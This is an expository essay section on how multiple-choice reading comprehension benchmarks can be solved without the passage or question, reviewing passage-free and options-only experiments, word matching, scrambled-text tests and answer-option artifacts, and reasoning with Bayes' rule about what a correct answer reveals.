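Kaushik and Lipton list RACE among the tests they did not examine. Two tests they did examine, the Children's Book Test and Who-did-What, offer candidate answers, but a program made the questions by deleting words, and no teacher wrote the distractors. Their 2018 paper is therefore at best suggestive evidence about exam-style multiple choice, which later experiments tested directly.

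### Exam questions without the passage

Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, used three tests with four options per question. RACE++ adds college-level questions to RACE. Cosmos QA requires common-sense inferences about everyday situations, and ReClor tests logical reasoning at the level of graduate students. For each test they trained two versions of a neural network called ELECTRA. One version had the passage during training and testing, and the other never had it. They then tried every version on all three tests:

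| Trained on | Passage | RACE++ | Cosmos QA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | Yes | 85.0% | 70.1% | 48.6% |
| RACE++ | No | 57.3% | 54.0% | 34.8% |
| Cosmos QA | Yes | 66.8% | 84.5% | 41.2% |
| Cosmos QA | No | 38.7% | 68.5% | 27.8% |
| ReClor | Yes | 52.7% | 41.7% | 69.8% |
| ReClor | No | 31.3% | 33.1% | 51.8% |

Without passages, the systems scored 57.3% on RACE++, 68.5% on Cosmos QA and 51.8% on ReClor, each on the test it had trained for. Guessing would score 25% on any of the three. The systems' margin over guessing was 54% of the normal system's on RACE++, 73% on Cosmos QA and 60% on ReClor.

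Liusie and colleagues attribute much of a system's success without the passage to "world knowledge". For example, one RACE++ question asks for the name of a girl's sister and offers David as an option, which a system can rule out by knowing that David is usually a male name. The passage-free system trained on RACE++ also got 54.0% on Cosmos QA. Quirks of one test, such as the way its writers phrase correct answers, should not help on a different test, so the system had learned something more general.

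That argument is strongest for this one pair of tests. The passage-free system trained on RACE++ scored only 34.8% on ReClor, 17 points below the 51.8% scored by the system trained on ReClor itself, even though the RACE++ system had over twenty times as many training questions. Much of the 51.8% therefore seems to depend on something particular to ReClor, either its subject matter or its wording. Even for Cosmos QA, transfer doesn't completely rule out wording as an explanation, because two sets of test writers can share writing habits.

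The passage-free results for *QuALITY* (2021) are harder to interpret. Its questions concern articles of about 5,000 tokens, many of them too long for the networks of the time. The best system, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 55.4% when given about 300 words of excerpts selected by a search program, and still scored 43.3% without any of the article. Longformer, which could take in up to 4,096 tokens of the article, scored only 39.5%, lower than DeBERTaV3-large's score without the article.

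A small difference like this could mean that the article adds little or that the system can't use it. On QuALITY the second explanation clearly matters, because people who read the articles scored 93.5%. The paper suggests that the models were not using their input effectively. The difference between the two scores therefore depends on both the test and the system, and a system that read better would show a larger difference on the same questions.

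The passage-free score also changes how two systems compare. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the full text. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the text has added five times as much to the first system's score. Xia also measures what each system can do when it sees only the relevant sentences, and computes

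share recovered = (score with full text − score without text) / (score with relevant sentences − score without text)

If both systems reach 0.90 with the relevant sentences, the first recovers 0.50/0.80, or 63%, of the possible gain, and the second recovers 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The formula gives no meaningful result when the relevant sentences don't raise the score, which can happen when a system already answers the test well from memory.

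### How much the passage adds to one item

Average accuracy hides large differences between items. Liusie and colleagues measured these with two quantities from information theory. Suppose a passage-free system gives the four options probabilities of p₁ to p₄. Its uncertainty, or entropy, in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The effective number of options is 2^H. It is 4 when the system gives every option the same probability, and 1 when it is certain. If the system rules out two options and gives the other two equal probability, it is 2.

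Take a passage-free system that gives the key of the Mina item a probability of 0.7 and the distractors 0.1 each. Then

H = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 1.00 = 1.36 bits

and 2^1.36 is about 2.6. The item has four options on paper, but for this system it is about as uncertain as a blind choice among 2.6.

The information the passage adds is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it. If a second system reads the story and assigns a probability of 0.97 to the key and 0.01 to each distractor, its entropy is 0.24 bits and its effective number of options is 1.2. The passage has added 1.36 − 0.24, or about 1.1 bits. The most it could add on a four-option item is 2 bits, which would require moving a system from equal probabilities on all four options to a probability of 1 on one of them.

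Without the passage, many RACE++ items had an effective number of options close to 1. The passage-free system got 99% right on the 100 items where it was most certain and 24% on the 100 where it was least certain. Graduate students who answered without the passage also found the first group much easier. Liusie and colleagues then picked the 50 items where the passage added the most information and the 50 where it added the least. The passage raised the system's accuracy by 68 points on the first 50 and 3 points on the others. So RACE++ mixes items that depend heavily on the passage with items that hardly need it, and its passage-free score of 57% does not describe either kind.

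Both quantities measure certainty, and a system can be certain of a wrong answer, so Liusie and colleagues checked accuracy as well and adjusted the probabilities for overconfidence. The second quantity can also miss the passage's effect on the answer. Suppose a system without the passage gives 0.97 to a distractor, because the story contradicts what usually happens, and a system with the passage gives 0.97 to the key. The two entropies are equal, so by this formula the passage added nothing, even though it changed the answer from wrong to right. Such an item is very good evidence of reading, and comparing the probabilities option by option would identify it.

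### Language models and fresh texts

The systems in these experiments are now outdated. Current language models are much better at reading comprehension. Their training also covers far more facts, which could raise their scores with and without the passage. Asking about events that happened after a model's training is one way to limit this effect.

*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the news of a single day in March 2025. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,350 four-option questions and was instructed to make them answerable only with the source article. Without the article, the smallest models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families scored 27% to 31%, and the largest scored 54% to 57%. With it, most models above about 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95%, but those with a billion or fewer reached only 55% to 60%.

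A score of 57% without the passage is surprisingly high for questions on the day's news. Li and colleagues note that many questions concerned stories that had been running for months. Some weren't about news at all, such as one on when the boxer George Foreman was born. Choosing a recent article isn't enough to keep questions independent of prior knowledge, and evidently neither is instructing the model that writes them to do so. The questions would also be a weaker test now, since newer models may have trained on news from March 2025.

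Other recent tests do much better, which shows that test makers can avoid the common fault of high scores without the passage. On *LongBench v2* (2024), which has four-option questions about very long documents, most models scored 25% to 30% without the document. They did best on the kinds of task where they might have seen the documents in training. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) built this check into its test, which asks about biographies. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters failed when given only the questions.

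Free-response questions are usually harder than multiple-choice questions to answer without the passage, because a system has no options to eliminate. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models answered only 2% to 6% of questions from the original SQuAD without the passage. They scored 52% to 56% on a later version of SQuAD, where about half the questions have no answer in the passage and the prompt allowed the reply "unanswerable". A system that always gave that reply would score about 50%.

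In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), stored facts account for nearly all of the models' success without a passage. Ordinary models with up to 3 billion parameters answered 11% to 40% of SQuAD questions without the passage, while models trained on anonymized text answered at most 2%. The ordinary models did much better than the larger OLMo models, so the two studies presumably used different prompts or marking.

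A model that remembers an answer may not use it when it is also given a passage. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B passages that contradicted well-known facts. The model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than its own in 88% of cases on one set of 400 questions and 98% on another. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a contradicting passage at least 94% of the time, even on the facts they were most certain about. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models saw an irrelevant passage before a question they could normally answer. They no longer gave the answer they knew in over 60% of cases.

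Subtracting a passage-free score from a normal one therefore doesn't show how much of the normal score comes from reading. A model that scores 57% without articles and 95% with them may be using the article for nearly every question. However, the conflict experiments mostly pair short factual questions with passages that state the answer outright. On an exam question about an author's attitude, a model has more room to rely on what authors usually think.

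### Matching words

A system can also have the whole passage and make very little use of it. The word-matching program that Richardson and colleagues tried on MCTest is a good example because every step is visible. For each option, the program lists all the words in the question and the option. It then moves a window, with as many words as the list, along the passage one word at a time and adds up the weights of the words in the window that are on the list. A word's weight is log(1 + 1/n), where n is how often it occurs in the passage, so rare words count for more. The option's score is the highest total from any window. The program then subtracts up to one point if the option's words are far from the question's words in the passage.

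On the Mina item, the first part scores option C, that she was afraid of the dog on the bridge, at 4.7, the correct answer at 3.8, and A and D at 2.2 each. The best window for C begins at "her grandfather's house" and runs past "on the bridge". The second part doesn't change the order, so the program picks C. The correct answer scores lower than C because most of its words, such as "gone" and "wanted", never occur in the story.

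Many MCTest questions were easier for the program. On the smaller batch of 160 stories, it answered 66% of the test questions correctly, including 76% of those that needed only one sentence of the story and 58% of those that needed several. On the larger batch, for which Richardson and colleagues had tightened the rules for distractors, it got 57% of the single-sentence questions and 56% of the multi-sentence ones. Requiring several sentences, which was meant to defeat word matching, made almost no difference on the larger batch.

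Better word matching raised scores further. The project's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists a purely lexical method from 2015 that scored 66% on the larger batch and 74% on the smaller. A system from the same year that analysed grammar and the roles of people and things in each event scored 70% and 75%. Scores on this test could therefore have risen a good deal over several years without any progress in understanding what stories mean.

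Test writers can block simple word matching. In QuALITY, picking the option with the largest share of its words in the article gives 26.6% accuracy, barely above chance. But answering without the article still gave 43.3%, so other shortcuts remained.

In a 2018 comparison of twelve datasets, Sugawara and colleagues tried to separate out the items that a system could solve by shallow means. They called an item easy if a neural network could solve it from the first two words of the question, or if the answer appeared in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the remaining items, which they called hard, the network's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 23.5% on RACE, from 75.5% to 28.7% on MCScript, a two-option test about everyday activities, and from 34.3% to 4.3% on MCTest.

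The method exaggerates these drops. On the hard items of MCTest and MCScript, the network did far worse than chance because Sugawara and colleagues had used the same type of network to sort the items. By removing every item that it got right from two words, they also removed most of its lucky guesses. The hard scores show that much of this network's total came from shallow success, but they are weak evidence of how another system would do.

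Two other findings from the comparison don't have this problem. The network scored 36.4% on RACE with only the first word of each question, against 42.7% with the full question, and 70.9% on MCScript, against 75.5%. The researchers also labelled samples by hand, without knowing which items were easy or hard. They judged that the hard items, which had survived the filter, more often required combining several sentences (77% against 59% of the easy items on RACE, and 73% against 47% on MCTest).

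### Scrambled passages

If a system mainly matches words, it should not mind much what order they come in. Sugawara and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training BERT on normal items and then altering the passages of new ones. These are its scores on RACE and MCTest:

| What BERT saw of the passage | RACE | MCTest |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 68.8% | 87.8% |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8% | 82.5% |
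| No function words (such as "the", "of") | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 59.7% | 70.6% |
| All words shuffled | 51.7% | 47.2% |
| No passage | 41.0% | 32.5% |

Having the passage raised scores on RACE by 27.8 points. About 93% of that gain remained when the sentences were put in random order, 67% when the words were shuffled within each sentence, and 38% when they were shuffled across the whole passage. For MCTest the corresponding figures are 90%, 69% and 27%. Deleting "not", "every", "if" and other logical words lowered BERT's score on RACE by about one point, and deleting words such as "because" lowered it by less than a point.

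Many RACE items could therefore be solved with very little grammar. In one, a teacher starts class by calling up pupils individually to praise them. BERT still chose "He praises his students one by one" when the words of the passage were in random order. After shuffling all the words in a sample of 20 RACE items that BERT had originally solved, the researchers could find a reasonable basis for the answer in only 30% of them, but BERT still got 75% right. It must have used clues that people don't notice, in the options or in how the options relate to the vocabulary of the passage.

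But shuffling all the words in the passage lowered BERT's score by 17 points on RACE and 41 on MCTest, so a good part of its score depended on more than the presence of the right words. Some of that drop may have occurred just because BERT hadn't been trained on shuffled text. When the researchers trained it on shuffled passages as well, its score on shuffled passages rose from 51.7% to 54.7% on RACE and from 47.2% to 55.3% on MCTest.

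In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) scrambled the training items and tested BERT on normal ones. After training on scrambled passages, BERT scored 63.2% on the middle-school part of RACE and 56.6% on the high-school part, compared with 75.6% and 64.7% after normal training. On MCScript, it scored 86.5% after scrambled training and 87.7% after normal training. Even when trained without passages, BERT scored 48.1% on the middle-school part of RACE and 51.5% on the high-school part.

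Si and colleagues concluded that BERT does not need correct syntax to solve these tests, but their training experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that BERT didn't need word order to learn the task. BERT had already learned from huge amounts of ordinary text before it saw any test items, and the passages in the final test were intact. It could have learned how the task works from jumbled items and then used its earlier knowledge of word order to answer the normal ones.

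Their other experiment gives better evidence of what BERT did with a normal passage. They shuffled words from the question and the wrong options into a meaningless string and added it to the end of each passage. In one MCScript item, a woman wakes at 7:00, and the wrong option is 9:00 am. The string contained "wake", "morning", "up" and "9". A person would ignore it, but BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 41.0% on middle-school RACE, from 64.7% to 34.5% on high-school RACE, and from 87.7% to 36.2% on MCScript.

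The last figure, BERT's 36.2% on MCScript, is the most informative. MCScript has two options, so a system that was merely confused by the gibberish would have scored about 50%. BERT chose the wrong option more often than the right one, which means the added words led it there. Here the shortcut and the passage led to different answers, and BERT often followed the shortcut. This is much better evidence for Dunietz and colleagues' claim than a passage-free score, though it concerns a network from 2018. Today's models follow contradicting passages closely, and we can't assume that a string of shuffled words would mislead them.

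### Reading part of the passage

Even a system that reads properly may not need to read much of the passage. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained ELECTRA on full RACE++ items and then varied how much of each passage they showed it, from none to all. They also tested it on DREAM, which has three-option questions about conversations, and on transcripts of 200 speeches from the IBM-Debater collection, where it had to decide whether each speaker was for or against a given proposal.

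A second version of ELECTRA, trained without passages, scored 59.1% on RACE++ and 46.1% on DREAM, where chance is 25% and 33%. On the speeches it scored exactly 50%, which is chance. The collection has equal numbers of speeches for and against each proposal, so knowing the proposal doesn't help a system identify the speaker's side. A balanced design like this prevents a system from answering from the question alone, however much it knows about the subject.

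The test doesn't require a system to use the whole speech. With the manual transcripts, the system scored 65.0% on the full input and 64.5% on the first fifth of it. It scored 58.0% on a fifth taken from a random place and 52.5% on the last fifth. Speakers usually say early on which side they are taking. The "full" input was incomplete, because the system could take in only 512 tokens and the speeches averaged about 1,000.

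On RACE++, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the system saw more of the passage. Raina and colleagues infer that the information needed for the answers is spread evenly through the texts. That is true of the test as a whole, but a single question may still depend on one sentence. If each question has its answer in one place, and those places are spread evenly, showing another tenth of the passage makes roughly another tenth of the questions answerable. Accuracy would therefore rise in the same way even if no question required connecting two sentences.

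## Clues in the wording of the options

The correct answer to the Mina item is also its longest option, with 11 words against 5, 9 and 5 for the distractors. It is the only one that joins two statements with "and". A system that always picked the longest option would get this item right without reading the story or the question.

An options-only test measures how well a system can score from the wording of the options alone. The tester removes the passage and the question, so the system sees only the four candidate answers. General knowledge is harder to apply without a question, so a score well above chance suggests that right and wrong options differ in ways a system can learn to recognise.

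### Why right and wrong options differ

Test writers produce the key and the distractors differently, which can make them differ in length, specificity, style and subject. The key has to be correct, so the writer bases it on the passage and adds enough detail to make it defensible. For example, "The soup was gone" would be an incomplete reason for Mina to go home, because she could have visited her grandfather without it. A distractor only has to be wrong and tempting, and the writer has to invent several.

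Most of these clues are weak on their own. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) is a logical reasoning test built mostly from questions in two graduate admission exams, the GMAT and the LSAT. Its right options were about 6% longer on average than its wrong ones. Some words also appeared in right options more often than expected. For example, 14 of the 25 uses of "thereby" were in right options, although only a quarter of all options are right. But "thereby" was among the most extreme of thousands of words, and a few would look unusual by chance.

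Si and colleagues tested a method that always picks the longest option. It scored 35.0% on the larger batch of MCTest and 29% on RACE, where chance is 25% for both. On MCScript2.0, a successor to MCScript with two options per question, it scored 58.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

### The Story Cloze Test

A program can combine many weak clues into a strong one. An early example comes from the Story Cloze Test, which gives a system the first four sentences of a story and two possible endings. According to *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016), which introduced the test, any model that does well on it "is demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

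The test's designers tried to keep the wording of the endings from giving away the answer. They had the same crowd worker write both endings for a story, so differences between writers couldn't reveal which was correct. Both endings had to use a character from the story and sound realistic when read alone. The designers also tried nine simple methods on the test, and all scored close to chance.

The worker who wrote the two endings had to make one complete the story sensibly and the other spoil it. In one item, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he admits that he wanted her to like him more. The right ending is "The girl found this charming, and gave him a second chance." The wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected." The wrong ending sounds odd even to someone who hasn't read the story.

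Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) compared the wording of right and wrong endings across the whole test in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*. Right endings were slightly longer on average (8.75 words against 8.47) and used more pronouns and exclamation marks, while wrong endings used more negative words, such as "hates".

They then trained a simple classifier that saw only one ending at a time. Its features were the ending's length, its sequences of four characters, and its sequences of up to five words, with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by labels for their part of speech. Training gives each feature xᵢ a weight wᵢ, and the classifier converts the weighted sum into a probability:

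P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)))

Here b is a constant that the classifier also learns. The classifier was correct on 64.5% of single endings, where chance is 50%. When it chose between the two endings of a story, it scored 72.4%. Most of this increase is expected from comparing two options. If the scores of right and wrong endings followed two bell curves of equal width, 64.5% on single endings would imply about 70% on pairs.

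The best system at the time scored only 2.3 points more than this classifier. Schwartz and colleagues also built a language model that did use the story, and it scored 67.7%. Combining it with the style features gave 75.2%, a new record. A score of 72% on this test was therefore not evidence of understanding stories, although these results don't show that earlier systems relied on style.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the clues come from the writing task. The classifier distinguished the right endings from the stories' original endings with 68.5% accuracy. Both kinds complete the story sensibly, but only the original endings were written by the person who wrote the rest of the story.

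### The odd one out

Some clues depend on comparing the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gives an example from ARC, the set of school science questions. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the options, wrote that most of them could be found in a kitchen and correctly chose the car engine.

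The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. This time the model chose the glass bottle as the exception and got the item wrong. This is only one example, but it shows how the clue worked, because the question and the science stayed the same.

The same thing can easily happen in a reading test. Suppose the three distractors in the Mina item were "She had lost her hat", "She had lost her gloves" and "She had lost her scarf". Each would be a plausible mistake for a careless reader, but the correct option, about soup, would stand out.

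Chandak and colleagues found a simple case in MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. A question about the change in entropy of a gas has ten numerical options. Nine end in the unit J/K, and the correct answer is a plain "0". In another question, about bacterial cells, the correct answer lists six cell components and most of the other options list three.

### Training a classifier on options alone

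To find out how common such clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. If a benchmark had training items, they used those. Otherwise they trained the model on a random half of the test and measured its accuracy on the other half. The last column of this table corrects for guessing.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options-only classifier | Corrected score |
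|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 0.91 |

MMLU, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA test academic knowledge, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. None of them tests reading a passage, though HellaSwag comes closest because models must choose how a short description continues.

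Three of the benchmarks are revisions of earlier ones, and the revisions did not remove the clues. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, which lowers the score expected from guessing to 10%. But GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote the added wrong options, while the correct answer came from the original exam. If the classifier could recognise the model's writing, it could narrow the choice to the original four options. On MMLU, where it had four options to choose from, it was right 39% of the time, which could explain nearly all of its 41% on MMLU-Pro. This is only a likely explanation, because Chandak and colleagues didn't check which options the classifier was ruling out, and the two tests don't contain exactly the same questions.

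The new distractors also had other faults. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check test items against 19 rules for writing exam questions. It found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items, and more than one correct option in 10% and 22%. In one MMLU-Pro item, the key is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. Faults like this lower a model's score without making the test a better measure of what the model knows.

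GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to have fewer faulty items. According to *BenchMarker*, 4% of its items have several correct answers, compared with 18% in HellaSwag, and 43% have options of noticeably different length, compared with 52%. But its wrong endings still come from the language model that generated HellaSwag's. Removing ambiguous items may even have helped the classifier, because a wrong ending that is nearly as good as the correct one is probably hard to distinguish from it.

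TruthfulQA changed in the opposite direction. After outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original, a new version came out with only one wrong option per question. The classifier still got 83% on it.

These clues matter more when a system has had a chance to learn them. When it saw only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without training and 41% after training. But models that received only a prompt did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so the cleaning removed some clues that even an untrained model can use. The classifier's score is a better guide to what a model could exploit after training on similar items than to what an ordinary language model exploits without that training.

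### Options-only scores on reading tests

The best evidence about reading comes from Liusie and colleagues, who also trained their network on options alone. Adding the question and then the passage shows how much each contributes:

| Test | Options only | With the question | With the question and passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 41.8% | 57.3% | 85.0% |
| Cosmos QA | 57.4% | 68.5% | 84.5% |
| ReClor | 49.0% | 51.8% | 69.8% |

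Given only the options, the network kept 28% of the margin over chance (25%) that it had with the full input on RACE++, and 54% on each of the other two datasets. Including the question hardly helped on ReClor. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because many ReClor questions are generic, such as those asking which option most strengthens the argument.

Liusie and colleagues also tried each options-only network on the other tests. On Cosmos QA, the one trained on RACE++ scored 21.4% and the one trained on ReClor scored 18.3%, both below chance. The clues that marked correct answers in RACE++ and ReClor must have been slightly more common among the wrong options in Cosmos QA. Clues in the options therefore seem to be mostly specific to each test.

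This also helps to explain how a network trained on RACE++ without passages got 54.0% on Cosmos QA. If it had done so only because the two tests' writers worded right answers in similar ways, the options-only network should have done well too. It didn't, which supports Liusie and colleagues' view that the first network was applying general knowledge, for which it needed the question. On ReClor, however, the network trained on RACE++ scored 34.0% with only the options and 34.8% with the question as well, so the little that transferred there was in the options.

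Yu and colleagues used options-only results to divide ReClor's 1,000 test items into two groups. They trained five kinds of network on the options, four times each. If any network got an item right in all four runs, the item counted as easy. A network that guessed blindly would do this on about 4 items in 1,000, but the five networks together did it on 440. These are the scores of RoBERTa-large, one of the strongest networks they tested, on both groups:

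| | 440 easy items | 560 hard items |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa-large, complete items | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| The same, trained first on RACE | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Graduate students, complete items | 57.1% | 67.2% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that the networks were good at exploiting clues and poor at reasoning. The division into easy and hard items somewhat exaggerates this. The four runs of a network start from the same pretrained model and use the same training items, so a lucky choice in one run is likely to recur in the others. Many items answered correctly by luck therefore ended up in the easy group, which is why the options-only network scored below chance on the hard ones.

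The differences within each column are more informative. Giving the model the passage and question added 6 points on the easy items and 17.5 on the hard ones. Training it on RACE first added another 3 and 14 points. About four-fifths of the additional right answers were on the hard items, where the options didn't give away the answer. The easy items therefore made the improvement look smaller in the overall score. The students' results are weak evidence, since only ten students took part and each answered ten items.

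Test writers can reduce these clues. *QuALITY* used mostly different people to write its training and test questions, so that a system couldn't benefit from learning one person's style. This doesn't remove habits that most writers share, and the Story Cloze Test shows that those habits can be enough to reveal the right answer.

In *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) went further by setting rules for the wording and length of all four options. A network that saw the questions and options but no passage scored 37.2% on their test, compared with 47.1% on RACE. In *SCDE* (2020), English teachers wrote distractors for an exam in which students put missing sentences back into a text. A network trained to spot the distractors without the text scored only 38% on F1, which combines the share of distractors it found with the share of its picks that were distractors. Experienced writers can evidently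 make wrong options that look much like right ones.

### Guessing the missing question

Researchers disagree about how to interpret a high options-only score. Chandak and colleagues argue that any accuracy above chance without the question makes it less certain that the normal score reflects an ability to answer questions. They accept that a model may not use the clues when it can see the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger reply that a model can also succeed without the question by using skills that the test is meant to measure.

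They gave 12 language models 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. With only the options, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then sorted 180 written replies to ARC items, from three of the models, by the strategies they described:

- recalling a fact that makes one option stand out as true;
- ruling out options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass;
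- identifying what several options have in common;
- guessing the original question and answering it;
- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number.

In their view, only the last strategy clearly bypasses what the test is supposed to measure. In one item from *BenchMarker*, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can because it is recyclable. The second route requires the knowledge the question was meant to test.

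The main evidence for the second route comes from comparing right and wrong choices. When a model guessed the question and picked the right option, its guess meant the same as the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%.

This striking difference doesn't show that the guess led to the answer. A model could choose the soda can because it is the odd one out and then invent a question to justify its choice. Because the can is the right answer, that question would probably resemble the original. A model that had chosen motor oil would invent a question whose answer is motor oil, which could hardly match the original. The figures would therefore look much the same whether the model guessed the question first or chose the answer first. Balepur and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the models saw some of the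 items in training, although no guess matched the original question word for word.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The argument also depends on whether a model's written reasoning describes how it actually chose. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. First, models mostly gave the same answer with written reasoning as without it. Second, given only the reasoning, GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option more than 90% of the time. Third, they altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana", and the models always either mentioned the alteration or changed their answer.

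These checks rule out some kinds of misleading reasoning. But a duplicated answer or a banana is easy to notice, and a model that mentions it might still be influenced by a slight difference in length or phrasing that it doesn't mention. GPT-5's success shows that the reasoning fits the chosen answer, but a justification written after the choice would fit it too. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

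Their accuracy figures are another reason for caution, because reasoning in writing significantly improved options-only scores in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On ARC, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 49.1% without written reasoning and 51.8% with it. The models achieved most of their success without writing out any steps. They may follow the same steps internally, as the researchers suggest, or the written steps may have little to do with their success.

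The clues that appear in models' replies also differ from the ones that work. On ARC, replies that described a superficial cue had about half the odds of being right, after adjusting for the other strategies and the model. On MMLU there was no clear effect. Yet Chandak and colleagues' classifier did well on several benchmarks from the options alone. The useful clues may be statistical patterns that a model can learn but that wouldn't appear in its written reasoning.

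### Why reading tests are different

Balepur and colleagues' point is reasonable for a test of knowledge. A model that infers a question about recycling from the options and correctly identifies the recyclable item has shown some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. *BenchMarker* also found little practical harm from items with superficial clues. It counted an item as having a shortcut if models could solve it from the options alone but failed to guess the question. Removing those items did not change the ranking of ten models, even though the top four were within about two points of one another.

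This defence doesn't apply to reading comprehension, because a model that works out the question from the options still lacks the passage. Suppose a model is given only the four options of the Mina item and correctly guesses that the question is why a girl went home before reaching her grandfather's house. That inference is clever, but it doesn't reveal what happened on the bridge. If the model then picks B because it is the most complete explanation, it gets full credit for understanding a story it hasn't read.

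This item would have no shortcut under the rule in *BenchMarker*, because the guessed question matches the original. That rule reduces the share of TruthfulQA items that count as flawed from 83% to 6%. A reading test needs a stricter rule that counts an item as flawed if the correct answer can be reliably found without the passage, however much skill that takes.

Good readers also use what they already know. A reader of the Mina story, for example, uses general knowledge to interpret the overturned pot and the dog. Without penalising this, a test can try to prevent someone who has only the options from using general knowledge instead of the story. It can include distractors that are just as plausible as the key to anyone who hasn't read the passage.

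People can also take advantage of weak distractors. Liusie and colleagues had graduate students answer RACE++ items without the passages. The students got 92% right on the items where the passage-free network's predictions were most certain, and 32% on those where its predictions were least certain.

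## What a correct answer says about a person and about a machine

Dunietz and colleagues based their third claim on the view that when a person does well on a multiple-choice test, we can make strong assumptions about what that person "must know or do to succeed", but we can't do the same for a machine. At least one of those assumptions evidently fails for people too, since the graduate students got exam questions right without the passages.

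### From a score to an ability

The 2020 paper doesn't list the assumptions, but an ordinary case brings them out. A twelve-year-old gets 18 of 20 reading items right, and her teacher concludes that she can understand stories of that kind. The teacher is assuming that:

1. she had not seen the items before;
2. she had not trained on thousands of similar items;
3. she read the passages and used them to choose her answers;
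4. she has the ordinary understanding of the stories that the test never asks about, such as who was where;
5. she would do about as well on other questions.

If the student had seen the items in advance, drilled on the format or skipped the passages, there would be another explanation for her right answers. Even if she read every word, the teacher's conclusion covers more than the 20 items, so it also depends on what else she understood and how she would do elsewhere.

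### How much a right answer counts

The weight of a right answer depends on how likely someone without understanding was to give it as well. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds of understanding after a right answer = odds before × P(right | understands) / P(right | does not understand)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone who understands the passage gets 95% of items right and a non-reader gets 35%. One right answer then favours understanding by 0.95/0.35, or 2.7 to 1. If the non-reader instead gets 57%, the score of Liusie and colleagues' passage-free system on RACE++, the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1. Starting from even odds, one right answer raises the probability of understanding to 73% in the first case and about 63% in the second.

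We combine several answers by multiplying their factors. The factor for a mistake is 0.05/0.65 with the weaker non-reader and 0.05/0.43 with the stronger one.

| Result | Non-reader scores 35% | Non-reader scores 57% |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 2.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Ten right out of ten | 21,700 to 1 | 165 to 1 |
| Eight right out of ten | 17 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

The non-reader answers 57% of questions correctly. If we assume that a reader who understands the text answers 95% correctly, a score of eight out of ten is slightly better evidence for the non-reader than for understanding. A reader who usually scores 80% would fit the result better than either.

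Multiplying the factors also assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that once we know whether the test-taker understands, one answer does not help predict another. Real tests often violate this assumption because several items share a passage, and one habit, such as preferring the longest option, can succeed on many items together. In the extreme case, a non-reader's shortcut works on all ten items or on none. The non-reader then has a 57% chance of a perfect score, instead of the 0.4% chance under independence. A reader whose mistakes are independent has a 60% chance, so a perfect score would be little evidence of understanding.

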